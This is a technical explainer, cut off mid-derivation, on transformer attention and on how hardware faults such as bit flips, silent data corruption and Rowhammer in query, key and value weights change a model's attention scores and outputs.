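# How faults in query, key and value weights change what a transformer does

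## How attention computes its output

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, most often text, and nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are numbers learnt in training and held in memory while the model runs. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the sequence. It uses three matrices of parameters: the query projection $W_Q$, the key projection $W_K$ and the value projection $W_V$. A hardware fault, electrical noise or coarse rounding can make some of these stored numbers wrong. How much harm a wrong number does depends on where it enters the calculation, so it helps to understand the correct calculation first.

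*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a machine translation system that used attention instead of recurrence, the older method of processing a text one word at a time.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, is a convenient example because Meta has published its dimensions. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and each token's vector has 4,096 numbers. This width is called $d$.

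The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from a token's vector and adds the result to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's original vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer's output stays in the sum unless a later layer adds something that cancels it.

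Each layer has an attention part followed by a feed-forward part. Attention lets a token take in information from other tokens. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, so attention is the only way one token can influence another. In Llama 3.1 8B, the feed-forward part expands each token's 4,096 numbers to 14,336, applies a non-linear function and projects the result back down to 4,096.

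Before each part, the model normalises the vector. Llama models use root-mean-square normalisation, which divides the residual vector $r$ by its typical size and multiplies each entry by a learnt gain $g_i$:

$$x_i = g_i \, \frac{r_i}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_j r_j^2}}$$

(In practice a tiny constant under the root prevents division by zero.) Doubling every entry of $r$ leaves $x$ unchanged, so attention and the feed-forward part respond to the relative sizes of the entries and not to the overall length of the vector. The addition, on the other hand, goes to the unnormalised $r$. A whole layer is therefore

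$$r' = r + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(r)), \qquad r'' = r' + \text{FeedForward}(\text{norm}(r')).$$

The 2017 design put the normalisation after each addition instead, which matters to anyone comparing old results with new ones.

### One head, step by step

An attention layer contains several heads, which run the same kind of computation in parallel with different parameters. For a single head of width $m$, let $x_t$ be the normalised vector of the token at position $t$.

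The head starts with three matrix multiplications:

$$q_t = W_Q x_t, \qquad k_t = W_K x_t, \qquad v_t = W_V x_t.$$

Three weight matrices turn a token's $d$ input features into its query, key and value, each with $m$ numbers. Each matrix has $m$ rows and $d$ columns. Rows correspond to head coordinates and columns to input features, so the parameter in row $i$ and column $j$ of $W_Q$ sets how much of input feature $j$ goes into coordinate $i$ of the query. *QK-WANDA* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) uses the same layout. Vaswani and colleagues write the matrices transposed, with input features as rows, so a reader who moves between papers has to check the layout to know what "row 5" refers to. Some models, though not Llama models, also add a learnt constant (a bias) to each coordinate.

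Next the head compares the query of token $t$ with the key of every token $j$. The attention score is their dot product, scaled down by the square root of the head width:

$$s_{t,j} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{m}}$$

The scaling compensates for the number of terms in the sum. If the entries of $q$ and $k$ were independent with mean 0 and variance 1, as Vaswani and colleagues assume for illustration, their dot product would have variance $m$. At $m = 128$, the dot product would typically have a size of about 11, and dividing by $\sqrt{m}$ brings it back to about 1. They scale it because they suspect that large dot products would push the softmax that follows into a region where its gradients are tiny, leaving almost no signal for training.

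A language model must predict each token without access to the tokens after it. The causal mask enforces this by setting $s_{t,j}$ to minus infinity whenever $j$ is later than $t$.

The softmax then turns the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{t,i}}}$$

Masked positions get a weight of exactly zero, because $e^{-\infty} = 0$. The remaining weights are positive and sum to 1, so raising one token's weight lowers the total weight of the others. The weights depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 3 to every score changes nothing. A token whose score is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times its weight, and a token whose score is 5 higher gets about 148 times.

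The head's output is the average of the values under these weights:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v_j$$

This vector has only $m$ numbers. The output projection $W_O$ maps it back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds $W_O\, o_t$ to $r_t$. Because $W_O$ maps in the opposite direction to the other three matrices, a head's share of it has $d$ rows and $m$ columns, and its columns correspond to the head coordinates.

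### A worked example

This computation can be done by hand in two dimensions. Let $d = m = 2$, let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ all be the identity matrix, and let three tokens have normalised vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Each token's query, key and value then equal its own vector. The query at token 3 is $(1,1)$, and the mask excludes no tokens for this query because token 3 is the last.

| Token $j$ | Key and value | $q_3 \cdot k_j$ | Score (÷ √2) | Exponential | Attention weight | Contribution to the output |
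|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.248 | (0.248, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.707 | 2.028 | 0.248 | (0, 0.248) |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.414 | 4.113 | 0.503 | (0.503, 0.503) |

The exponentials sum to 8.169, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output, computed from the unrounded weights, is (0.752, 0.752). Its two coordinates are equal because tokens 1 and 2 receive equal weights. If $W_O$ is the identity as well and the residual vector of token 3 is also $(1,1)$, adding the output to that vector gives (1.752, 1.752).

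The mask excludes later tokens at the other two positions. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 and its output is $(1, 0)$. Token 2 has scores of 0 and 0.707, weights of 0.330 and 0.670, and an output of $(0.330, 0.670)$.

Without the division by √2, token 3's attention weight on itself would be 0.576 instead of 0.503. This change is small at width 2, but at width 128 the unscaled scores would be more than eleven times the scaled ones, and a single token would often receive almost all the weight.

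The example is artificial in two ways. In a trained model the three matrices differ, so a token's query need not resemble its own key. The example also doesn't encode position, so swapping tokens 1 and 2 would leave token 3's output unchanged.

### Where a head reads from and what it copies

$W_Q$ and $W_K$ do a different job from $W_V$ and $W_O$. Substituting the projections into the score gives

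$$s_{t,j} = \frac{x_t^\top \,(W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{m}}, \qquad W_O\, o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j.$$

The product $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines which tokens the head reads from, and $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. They illustrate the separation with a thought experiment in which they run the model once, record every attention weight, and run it again with those weights frozen. In the attention-only models they study, with normalisation left out, the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, because the only non-linearity in those models is the softmax applied to the query-key scores.

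A head's values never affect its own attention weights, and its queries and keys are never part of what it copies. This separation holds only within one layer, because what the head copies goes into the residual stream, and later layers compute their queries and keys from that stream.

The attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product, so doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ changes no score. A large parameter in $W_Q$ may therefore have little effect, because the matching row of $W_K$ may be small. In the worked example, the product is the identity. In Llama 3.1 8B, it is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of rank at most 128, because the head's queries and keys have only 128 coordinates.

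### Many heads, fewer keys and values

According to *AQUA* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads in each layer, each with a width of 128. Software usually joins the 32 outputs end to end into a vector of 4,096 numbers and multiplies it by one large $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own block of $W_O$ and adding up the 32 results. Each head therefore adds a separate term to the residual stream, independently of the other heads in its layer.

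In the original multi-head design, every query head had its own key head and value head. This slows the model mainly when it generates text, because the hardware has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens at every step. Multi-query attention reduces the loading by using one key head and one value head for all the query heads. Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed a compromise called grouped-query attention, in which the query heads are divided into groups and each group shares one key head and one value head. A single group gives multi-query attention, and one group per query head gives the original design.

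Ainslie and colleagues tested grouped-query attention on T5-XXL, a Google model that reads a text with one network and writes with another. They averaged the key and value heads within each group, then trained the model for a further 5% of its original training. The multi-head version took 1.51 seconds per sample and averaged 47.2 across summarisation, translation and question-answering benchmarks. With eight groups it took 0.28 seconds and scored 47.1. With a single key and value head it took 0.24 seconds and scored 46.6. These results show that conversion takes little extra training, but not how a model built with grouping from the start would compare, because they did not train a grouped-query model of that size from scratch.

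Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads, eight key heads and eight value heads, so four query heads share each pair of key and value heads. In the usual numbering, query heads 1 to 4 use key head 1 and value head 1, query heads 5 to 8 use the next pair, and so on.

| Matrix | Heads | Shape for one head (rows × columns) | Shape for the whole layer | Parameters per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $W_Q$ | 32 | 128 × 4,096 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
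| $W_K$ | 8 | 128 × 4,096 | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 |
| $W_V$ | 8 | 128 × 4,096 | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 |
| $W_O$ | 32 | 4,096 × 128 | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |

$W_Q$ is four times as large as $W_K$ or $W_V$, so a parameter drawn at random from the three projections has a two-in-three chance of lying in $W_Q$. A parameter in $W_Q$ belongs to one query head, whereas one in $W_K$ or $W_V$ is shared by four query heads. Over all 32 layers, $W_Q$ and $W_K$ together hold about 671 million parameters, roughly 8% of the model and far fewer than the feed-forward parts hold. Ilin and Richtárik report a range of 4% to 16% for the 15 models they examined, which have 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

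### Rotary position embeddings

The steps described so far don't encode how far apart two tokens are. The most common remedy is rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Su, Lu and colleagues introduced in *RoFormer* (2021). *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes RoPE as the predominant method and lists the Llama and DeepSeek families among the models that use it.

RoPE groups the $m$ coordinates of a query or key into $m/2$ pairs and treats each pair as a point in a plane. It then rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Let $R_p$ stand for the whole set of rotations at position $p$. The score between a query at position $p$ and a key at position $u$ becomes

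$$\frac{(R_p\, q_p)\cdot(R_u\, k_u)}{\sqrt{m}} = \frac{q_p^\top R_{u-p}\, k_u}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

The two absolute positions cancel, leaving only the distance between the tokens. Rotation also preserves a vector's length, so RoPE changes the angle between query and key but not their lengths, and it adds no parameters. In the scheme Su and colleagues recommend, RoPE does not rotate the values, so position affects where a head reads from but not what it copies.

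The pairs rotate at different speeds. Pair $i$ turns by $\theta_i = b^{-2(i-1)/m}$ radians per position, where $b$ is a constant chosen by the designers. Su and colleagues set it to 10,000, and Meta raised it to 500,000 in Llama 3 to support longer texts. With $b = 500{,}000$ and $m = 128$, the fastest pair turns by one radian from one token to the next, while the slowest needs about 2.6 million tokens for one revolution. The fast pairs help the model distinguish neighbouring positions. Because the slow pairs hardly rotate within an ordinary document, their part of the score depends almost entirely on content.

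Implementations differ in which coordinates they pair. *RoFormer* pairs neighbours, such as 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the other common layout, which splits the vector into halves and pairs matching entries, so at width 128 coordinate 1 pairs with coordinate 65. Both layouts work equally well for the model, but the choice determines which two rows of $W_Q$ work together.

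### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A language model runs in two stages, prefill and decoding. In prefill it computes queries, keys and values for all the prompt's tokens in parallel. Under the causal mask, a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 500,500 query–key comparisons in every query head, and doubling the prompt roughly quadruples that number. In decoding the model produces one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next step.

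During decoding, the model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache, because recomputing everything at each step would be very slow. These keys and values stay valid as the text grows because the causal mask prevents a token's vectors from depending on later tokens. For each new token, a layer computes one query, one key and one value per head, appends the key and value to the cache, and compares the query with every key in it. The layer can then discard the query, which no later token will need, but the key and value stay in the cache for the rest of the text.

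Suppose the worked example continues with a fourth token, $(1,0)$. The cache already holds $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ as keys and as values, so the first three tokens require no new projections. The new query gives scores of 0.707, 0, 0.707 and 0.707, weights of 0.286, 0.141, 0.286 and 0.286, and an output of (0.859, 0.427).

The size of the cache is a simple product. Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, write it as

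$$2 \times B \times T \times L \times H \times m \times s,$$

where the 2 stands for keys and values, $B$ is the number of texts the model handles at once, $T$ the number of tokens in each, $L$ the number of layers with their own cache, $H$ the number of key heads per layer and $s$ the number of bytes per stored number. For Llama 3.1 8B at two bytes per number this comes to 131,072 bytes per token, or 1 GiB for a text of 8,192 tokens. With 32 key and value heads in place of 8, it would be 4 GiB.

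Some current models do not store their context in this form. Tan and colleagues surveyed 59 documented model releases up to September 2026 and found that attention designs remain varied, with more models mixing several mechanisms across their layers. Multi-head latent attention stores one compressed vector per token and derives the keys and values from it. Sparse attention lets each query use only some of the earlier tokens, although most versions still apply the softmax to the tokens they select. Linear attention and state space models combine earlier tokens into a running state of fixed size and keep no separate key for each token. The formulas above apply to sparse attention with little change, but they hardly apply to linear attention and state space models.

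### From the last layer to a prediction

After the last layer, the model normalises the residual vector once more and multiplies it by a final matrix, which gives one number for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts these numbers into probabilities for the next token. During decoding, the software either picks the most probable token or samples one according to the probabilities.

The usual measure of how good these probabilities are is perplexity. Give the model a real text of $N$ tokens $w_1, \dots, w_N$, and note the probability $p$ it assigned to each token that actually came next. The loss for a token is $-\ln p$, which is zero for a certain and correct prediction and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss:

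$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \ln p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better, and the minimum is 1. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its average loss is 1.386 and its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had picked evenly among four options each time. A model that spread its probability evenly over Llama 3's whole vocabulary would have a perplexity of 128,000.

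Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a rise of 0.1 in the loss always increases perplexity by about 10.5%. Two perplexities are comparable only if they were measured on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Because the loss is an average, the same rise can come from slightly worse predictions everywhere or from a few very bad ones.

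## What kind of fault it is and how large

To predict the effect of a flipped bit in $W_Q$, we need to know which bit flipped, because a single flip can change a parameter by less than a thousandth of its value or multiply it by about $10^{38}$. The effect also depends on what caused the fault, whether it is in memory or in a computation, how long it lasts and how many parameters it affects.

### Causes, and how long an error lasts

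High-energy particles and fluctuations in voltage or temperature can flip bits in a chip (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*). Engineers call these soft errors because they don't damage the chip. Wear and manufacturing defects cause permanent faults, which can recur whenever the chip uses the damaged part. Attackers can also flip bits with Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by rapidly accessing the rows next to them. Analog accelerators, which store parameters as physical quantities such as electrical conductance, add a small random error to every parameter they read. Rounding also introduces errors, which engineers accept because shorter numbers take less memory.

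| Cause | What goes wrong | How long it lasts | Typical extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle strike, voltage dip | A stored bit or one intermediate result | Until software rewrites the value, or for one calculation | One bit |
| Failing memory | Stored values | Until the hardware retires the damaged cells | One bit to several neighbouring parameters |
| Defective logic | Intermediate results | Whenever work passes through the defect | Many results, often in a regular pattern |
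| Rowhammer | Stored bits | Until software rewrites the value | A few bits, which the attacker may select |
| Analog noise | Every parameter the chip reads | Throughout use | Whole matrices |
| Rounding | Every stored parameter | As long as the rounded copy is in use | Whole matrices |

Memory faults and computation faults affect attention differently. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) models a memory fault as a flipped bit in a stored parameter and a computation fault as a flipped bit in an intermediate result. If a parameter of $W_K$ is wrong in memory, the model computes every token's key with it, in every text, until someone reloads the model. If a multiplier instead fails once while computing a single token's key, the parameter and the next token's key are still correct. But the wrong key stays in the KV cache, and all later tokens compare their queries with it. The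 same error in a query lasts for only one step, because the layer discards the query after using it.

An error can last for a longer or shorter time than its cause. A particle strike is over in an instant, but the flipped bit stays in memory. A permanently broken multiplier leaves the parameters intact and produces errors only when it is used. Some defects appear only intermittently. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 machines that a cloud provider had kept out of production because they computed wrong results without any warning. On two of them, attention outputs were correct for most of the training run, with occasional bursts of errors.

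During training, a computation fault can end up in the parameters. A wrong gradient produces a wrong update, and the memory stores the wrong parameter exactly as it received it. Ma and colleagues found that models trained on the faulty machines drifted towards different parameters even though their pretraining loss stayed close to normal. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) describe some faults that look like ordinary numerical noise and others that cause brief spikes in the loss, lasting divergence of the parameters, or NaN ("not a number") values, which mark invalid results.

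The extent of a fault depends on the layout of the hardware, not the model's. In Llama 3.1 8B, a row of $W_Q$ has 4,096 parameters and one head's share of the matrix has 524,288. A physical row in a GPU's memory chips holds one or two kilobytes, enough for 512 to 1,024 16-bit parameters. NVIDIA does not publish how addresses map to these rows, so the matrix layout alone does not show which parameters share one. Smaller structures also fail, and *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one defective driver circuit in HBM3, the stacked memory of many data-centre GPUs, can corrupt 32 bits in a single access, or two neighbouring 16-bit parameters. A fault that covers exactly one head or one projection is therefore more likely to come from an experimenter than from a broken chip.

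### How the number format sets the size of the error

Most models store their parameters as floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign bit $s$, an exponent $E$ and a mantissa $M$ between 0 and 1:

$$x = (-1)^s \times 2^{E-\text{bias}} \times (1 + M)$$

Float16 has 5 exponent bits, 10 mantissa bits and a bias of 15. Bfloat16 also has 16 bits, but with 8 exponent bits, 7 mantissa bits and a bias of 127, so it covers a far wider range with less precision. Both formats reserve the highest exponent for infinity and NaN, and the lowest for zero and extremely small numbers.

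Number the exponent bits from $p = 0$ at the low end. Flipping bit $p$ changes $E$ by $2^p$, so the value changes by a factor of

$$2^{+2^p} \text{ (from 0 to 1)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2^{-2^p} \text{ (from 1 to 0)}.$$

Flipping exponent bit $p$ (counting from 0) changes a weight by a factor of $2^{2^p}$, so flipping the top bit is much worse than flipping any of the others. In float16 the top exponent bit is $p = 4$, which gives a factor of $2^{16}$, or 65,536. In bfloat16 it is $p = 7$, which gives a factor of $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$.

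A parameter of 0.02 equals $1.28 \times 2^{-6}$. In float16 its stored exponent is $-6 + 15 = 9$, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the exponent's top bit gives 11001, or 25, and the parameter becomes $1.28 \times 2^{10}$, about 1,311. In bfloat16 the stored exponent is 121, or 01111001. The same flip gives 249, and the parameter becomes about $7 \times 10^{36}$.

| Flipped bit | Float16 value | Bfloat16 value |
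|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| Sign | −0.0200 | −0.0200 |
| Top exponent bit | 1,311 | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |
| Second exponent bit | 0.000078 | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Exponent bit worth 4 | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Top mantissa bit | 0.0278 | 0.0278 |
| Lowest mantissa bit | 0.01999 | 0.0201 |

Only one of the 16 possible bit flips makes this parameter enormous. Flipping the sign bit changes it by twice its size. Ko and colleagues show that flipping one mantissa bit never changes a value by more than half its size. Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 moves the value towards zero, so the error cannot exceed the value's size.

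The same holds for nearly all parameters of ordinary size. Any floating-point number smaller than 2 in magnitude has a top exponent bit of 0, and flipping any other single bit leaves it below 2. In *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2025) counted the parameters of a fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and found that only 1,445 of about 124 million had magnitudes of 2 or more. About 37% had magnitudes between 0.004 and 0.0625, so 0.02 is a typical value. Flipping the top exponent bit of a parameter between 1 and 2 sets every exponent bit to 1, which gives infinity or NaN.

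The cause of a fault matters even when two faults have the same extent, because it affects which bit flips. If every bit is equally likely to flip, an accidental flip in a 16-bit parameter has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit. An attacker will look for a memory cell that flips that bit.

An 8-bit quantised parameter is an integer from −128 to 127 multiplied by a scale, so with a scale of 0.001 the memory holds 0.02 as 20. Flipping the lowest bit gives 0.021, and flipping the top bit, which counts as −128 in the usual encoding, gives −0.108. No single flip can change the parameter by more than 128 times the scale, here 0.128. Designers usually set the scale so that the largest parameter in a group just fits, which makes the worst flip about as large as that parameter. However, the scale is normally a floating-point number, and a flip in its top exponent bit would corrupt every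 parameter that shares it. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy recovers best with quantised integers, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16.

Rounding errors are far smaller than the worst bit flips. Bfloat16 stores 0.02 as 0.02002, an error of about 0.1%. With a scale of 0.001, 8-bit rounding moves a parameter within the representable range by at most 0.0005.

### What error-correcting memory catches and misses

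Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores check bits with each block of data. Each check bit records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When one bit flips, the hardware locates it from the combination of failed checks and flips it back. The common SEC-DED code (single-error correction, double-error detection) also detects any two flips in a block, but cannot locate them. Three or more flips can produce the same failed checks as a single flip elsewhere. The hardware then flips a correct bit and passes on the corrupted data without warning.

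*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) takes the ECC block on NVIDIA workstation GPUs to be 16 bytes, or eight 16-bit parameters. With ECC on, the single flip that turns 0.02 into 1,311 never reaches the model. Two flips in the same block cause a crash instead of a wrong answer. On NVIDIA's Ampere generation, the GPU aborts all running programs and stays unusable until someone resets it. During the reset, it permanently replaces the damaged memory row with a spare.

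The Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware, distinguishes four outcomes of a fault. A benign fault leaves the output unchanged, and protection such as ECC repairs a corrected one. A detected unrecoverable error triggers an alarm but no repair. Silent data corruption changes the output with no alarm at all. ECC turns many would-be silent errors into corrected or detected ones, but it has several gaps:

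- ECC protects stored data, so it cannot notice a multiplier that returns a wrong product. If software then writes that product to memory, ECC protects the wrong number.
- Some failures exceed the code's capacity. HBM3 chips have internal ECC that can repair a cluster of 16 bits, but the driver failure that Ko and colleagues describe corrupts 32.
- Some on-chip memory has no full ECC. Huang and colleagues give this as one reason for studying single-bit faults at all.
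- On GPUs with GDDR memory, the kind common in workstations, ECC is optional. It takes up memory and can slow the GPU down, and some cloud providers let customers switch it off.

Random soft errors rarely produce three flips in the same 16 bytes, but deliberate attacks can. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte blocks across four GPU models. They then attacked one of these GPU models with ECC on and caused both crashes and silent corruption. ECC therefore protects a shared GPU well against accidental errors, but an attacker may still be able to corrupt its memory.

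### Faults in real hardware

The clearest documented case of corrupted model parameters on a real GPU was a deliberate attack. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) targeted four memory banks on an NVIDIA A6000 with ECC off and obtained eight bit flips. Flipping the top exponent bit of one float16 parameter reduced the accuracy of image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. All five models were convolutional networks, so the experiment confirmed the mechanism but did not measure the effect on attention.

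Companies mostly report accidental faults as counts of faulty devices, interrupted jobs or repeated training steps, which are hard to convert into a rate of wrong parameters. *How Meta keeps its AI hardware reliable* (Meta, 2025) puts silent data corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with a historical figure of one per million for bit flips from soft errors. Both figures are shares of devices, not hourly rates.

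According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google repeated about 0.25% of training steps because it suspected silent corruption, and 6% of the repeats revealed a hardware error. Multiplying these rates gives roughly one confirmed corruption in 6,700 steps. The true rate may be higher, because Google repeated only the steps whose metrics looked suspicious.

In 2024 Meta published the interruptions from 54 days of training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 GPUs. Uncorrectable HBM3 errors, which the hardware reports, caused 72 interruptions, or one every 18 hours. Meta attributed only six to silent data corruption, and that count includes only the silent faults it eventually noticed.

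Smaller installations have also recorded memory failures. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) lists 112 errors since August 2024 on the H100 GPUs in the Delta supercomputer's AI extension, with a mean of 4,114 hours between errors. Only 24 were double-bit errors, uncorrectable memory errors or failed attempts to replace a memory row. Another 70 carried an error code that NVIDIA's manual does not explain in detail. The researchers think light use partly explains the long intervals.

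Memory type also makes a large difference. Ko and colleagues compare a Huawei study, which found an average of 35 raw errors per device per month in HBM2, a fast memory, with a ByteDance study, which found 0.07 in DDR4, an ordinary server memory. The Huawei rate is about 500 times as high, but the two companies ran different machines and workloads, and a single permanent defect in fast memory can produce many errors.

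The most direct evidence about attention comes from a study of 15 faulty machines by Ma and colleagues. After each attention or feed-forward computation, the researchers compared the result with that of a healthy machine and then overwrote it with the correct values so that errors could not accumulate. Nine machines produced wrong values in the forward pass of attention. The average share of output values that were wrong ranged from less than one in ten billion on the mildest machine to 2.9% on the worst. On all nine, errors were more frequent in attention than in the feed-forward part. At the worst moment on one machine, the wrong attention outputs differed from the correct ones by an average of 1,120 times the correct value. These machines had already failed tests, so the figures don't measure how common faulty hardware is.

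None of these rates is specific to query, key or value parameters. We can make a rough estimate for Llama 3.1 8B by assuming that every stored bit is equally likely to flip. The three projections hold about 805 million parameters, or 10% of the model, so about one random flip in ten would hit a query, key or value parameter. About one in 160 would hit the top exponent bit of such a parameter.

### Why experimental corruptions are not interchangeable

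Researchers usually study faults by corrupting a model on purpose rather than waiting for hardware to fail. They set parameters to zero, add random noise, round, prune (remove the parameters that seem least important) or flip bits. These methods produce errors of very different sizes and shapes. The comparison below uses one row of $W_Q$ with 4,096 parameters, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.02. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

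| Corruption | Parameters changed | Combined error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.0002 | 4,096 | 0.013 |
| 8-bit rounding with a scale of 0.001 | about 4,096 | 0.018 |
| Pruning the smallest 10% | 410 | 0.029 |
| Setting one parameter of 0.02 to zero | 1 | 0.02 |
| Setting the whole row to zero | 4,096 | 1.28 |
| Flipping the sign of one parameter of 0.02 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Flipping its top exponent bit in float16 | 1 | 1,311 |
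| Flipping its top exponent bit in bfloat16 | 1 | 6.8 × 10³⁶ |

Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 20 on every parameter, a thousand times the size of a typical parameter, to match the combined error of the float16 flip. This is far more than any realistic noise or rounding. Small random errors spread over a row also partly cancel when the head sums over 4,096 input features. A single large error affects the query only through the one input feature it multiplies, so it may have little effect on a token where that feature is close to zero. Whether a model tolerates 8-bit rounding therefore doesn't show whether it would tolerate an exponent flip, or vice versa. Pruning is even less like a random fault, because the experimenter selects the parameters that should matter least.

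In *GoldenTransformer*, Howard (2025) found that Gaussian noise on the parameters of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, reduced accuracy in every layer tested, while bit flips in GPT-2 significantly raised perplexity in only one of ten layers. These results do not establish that bit flips do less harm than noise, because Howard flipped only mantissa bits, which excluded the dangerous exponent bit, and the two experiments used different models, tasks and measures. The DistilBERT results also need caution because Howard reports ten layers for the model, whose standard version has six. Howard acknowledges that Gaussian noise does not capture the full range of real bit-level faults.

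Defective hardware produces different errors from random single-bit flips. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-centre GPU down to its logic gates and ran 63 small test programs with one signal at a time stuck at 0 or 1. Of about 600 million corrupted output values, 51% had become zero, 1% were infinity or NaN, and 48% were ordinary but wrong numbers. Fewer than 40% of the ordinary wrong numbers differed from the correct value in just one bit, and low-order bits flipped more often than exponent bits. The wrong values also tended to appear at regular intervals in memory, such as every 8 or 16 positions.

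These results cover permanent faults in processing logic. They don't show what a particle strike does to a stored parameter, for which a single bit flip remains a reasonable model. The large share of zeros also depends partly on the test set-up. The output memory initially held zeros, so a fault that prevented a calculation left a zero there. In a running model, the same fault might leave an old value instead.

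The timing of a computation fault also matters. A GPU computes each coordinate of a query by adding up thousands of products. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) explains that later additions can mask a fault, and that hardware errors are often much smaller than one would expect from the flipped bit. An experimenter who flips a bit in the finished result leaves out the effect of these later additions.

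Chai and colleagues distinguish three levels at which researchers can introduce faults. Changing parameters or layer outputs in software is fast and works well for studying memory faults, but it leaves out how the GPU carries out the calculation. Flipping bits in the data that individual GPU instructions use is closer to a real computation fault and still runs on current hardware. Simulating the chip's internal circuits is the most faithful method but extremely slow, and manufacturers do not publish the designs of their newest GPUs.

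## Faults in query and key weights

A fault that changes one parameter of $W_Q$ or $W_K$ makes one coordinate of some queries or keys wrong. This changes attention scores, and the softmax turns the changed scores into wrong attention weights. The head then mixes the correct values in the wrong proportions.

### From one parameter to the attention scores

Suppose the fault adds $\delta$ to the parameter in row $i$ and column $j$. Let $x_j(t)$ be input feature $j$ of the token at position $t$, $q_i(t)$ be coordinate $i$ of that token's query, and $k_i(u)$ be coordinate $i$ of the key at position $u$.

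A query coordinate is a sum of products, one for each input feature, and only one of these products contains the faulty parameter. A fault in $W_Q$ therefore changes $q_i(t)$ by $\delta\, x_j(t)$ and leaves the query's other coordinates alone. The score is also a sum of products, one for each head coordinate, so again only one term changes:

$$\Delta s_{t,u} = \frac{\delta\, x_j(t)\, k_i(u)}{\sqrt{m}} \quad \text{(fault in } W_Q\text{)}, \qquad \Delta s_{t,u} = \frac{\delta\, x_j(u)\, q_i(t)}{\sqrt{m}} \quad \text{(fault in } W_K\text{)}.$$

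Both formulas hold for a $\delta$ of any size, because the score is linear in each matrix. Ilin and Richtárik derive them for the case where the fault sets the parameter to zero. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both have a fault in row $i$, there is also a third term, the product of the two errors.

At width 128, with $x_j$ and $k_i$ both equal to 1, the score changes by about $0.088\,\delta$. Flipping the sign of a parameter of 0.02 changes the score by 0.0035, flipping the exponent bit worth 4 changes it by 0.027, and flipping the top exponent bit in float16 changes it by 116. Raising the score by 1 takes a $\delta$ of about 11. No other single flip in a parameter of ordinary size changes the score by close to 1, unless the input feature or the key coordinate is unusually large.

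Rotary embeddings complicate the formula slightly. The model rotates the query after the projection, so the error in coordinate $i$ spreads over the pair $(i, i')$ to which it belongs. For a query fault in the first coordinate of a pair that turns by $\theta$ per position, the change becomes

$$\Delta s_{t,u} = \frac{\delta\, x_j(t)}{\sqrt{m}} \Big( k_i(u)\cos\varphi - k_{i'}(u)\sin\varphi \Big), \qquad \varphi = (u-t)\,\theta.$$

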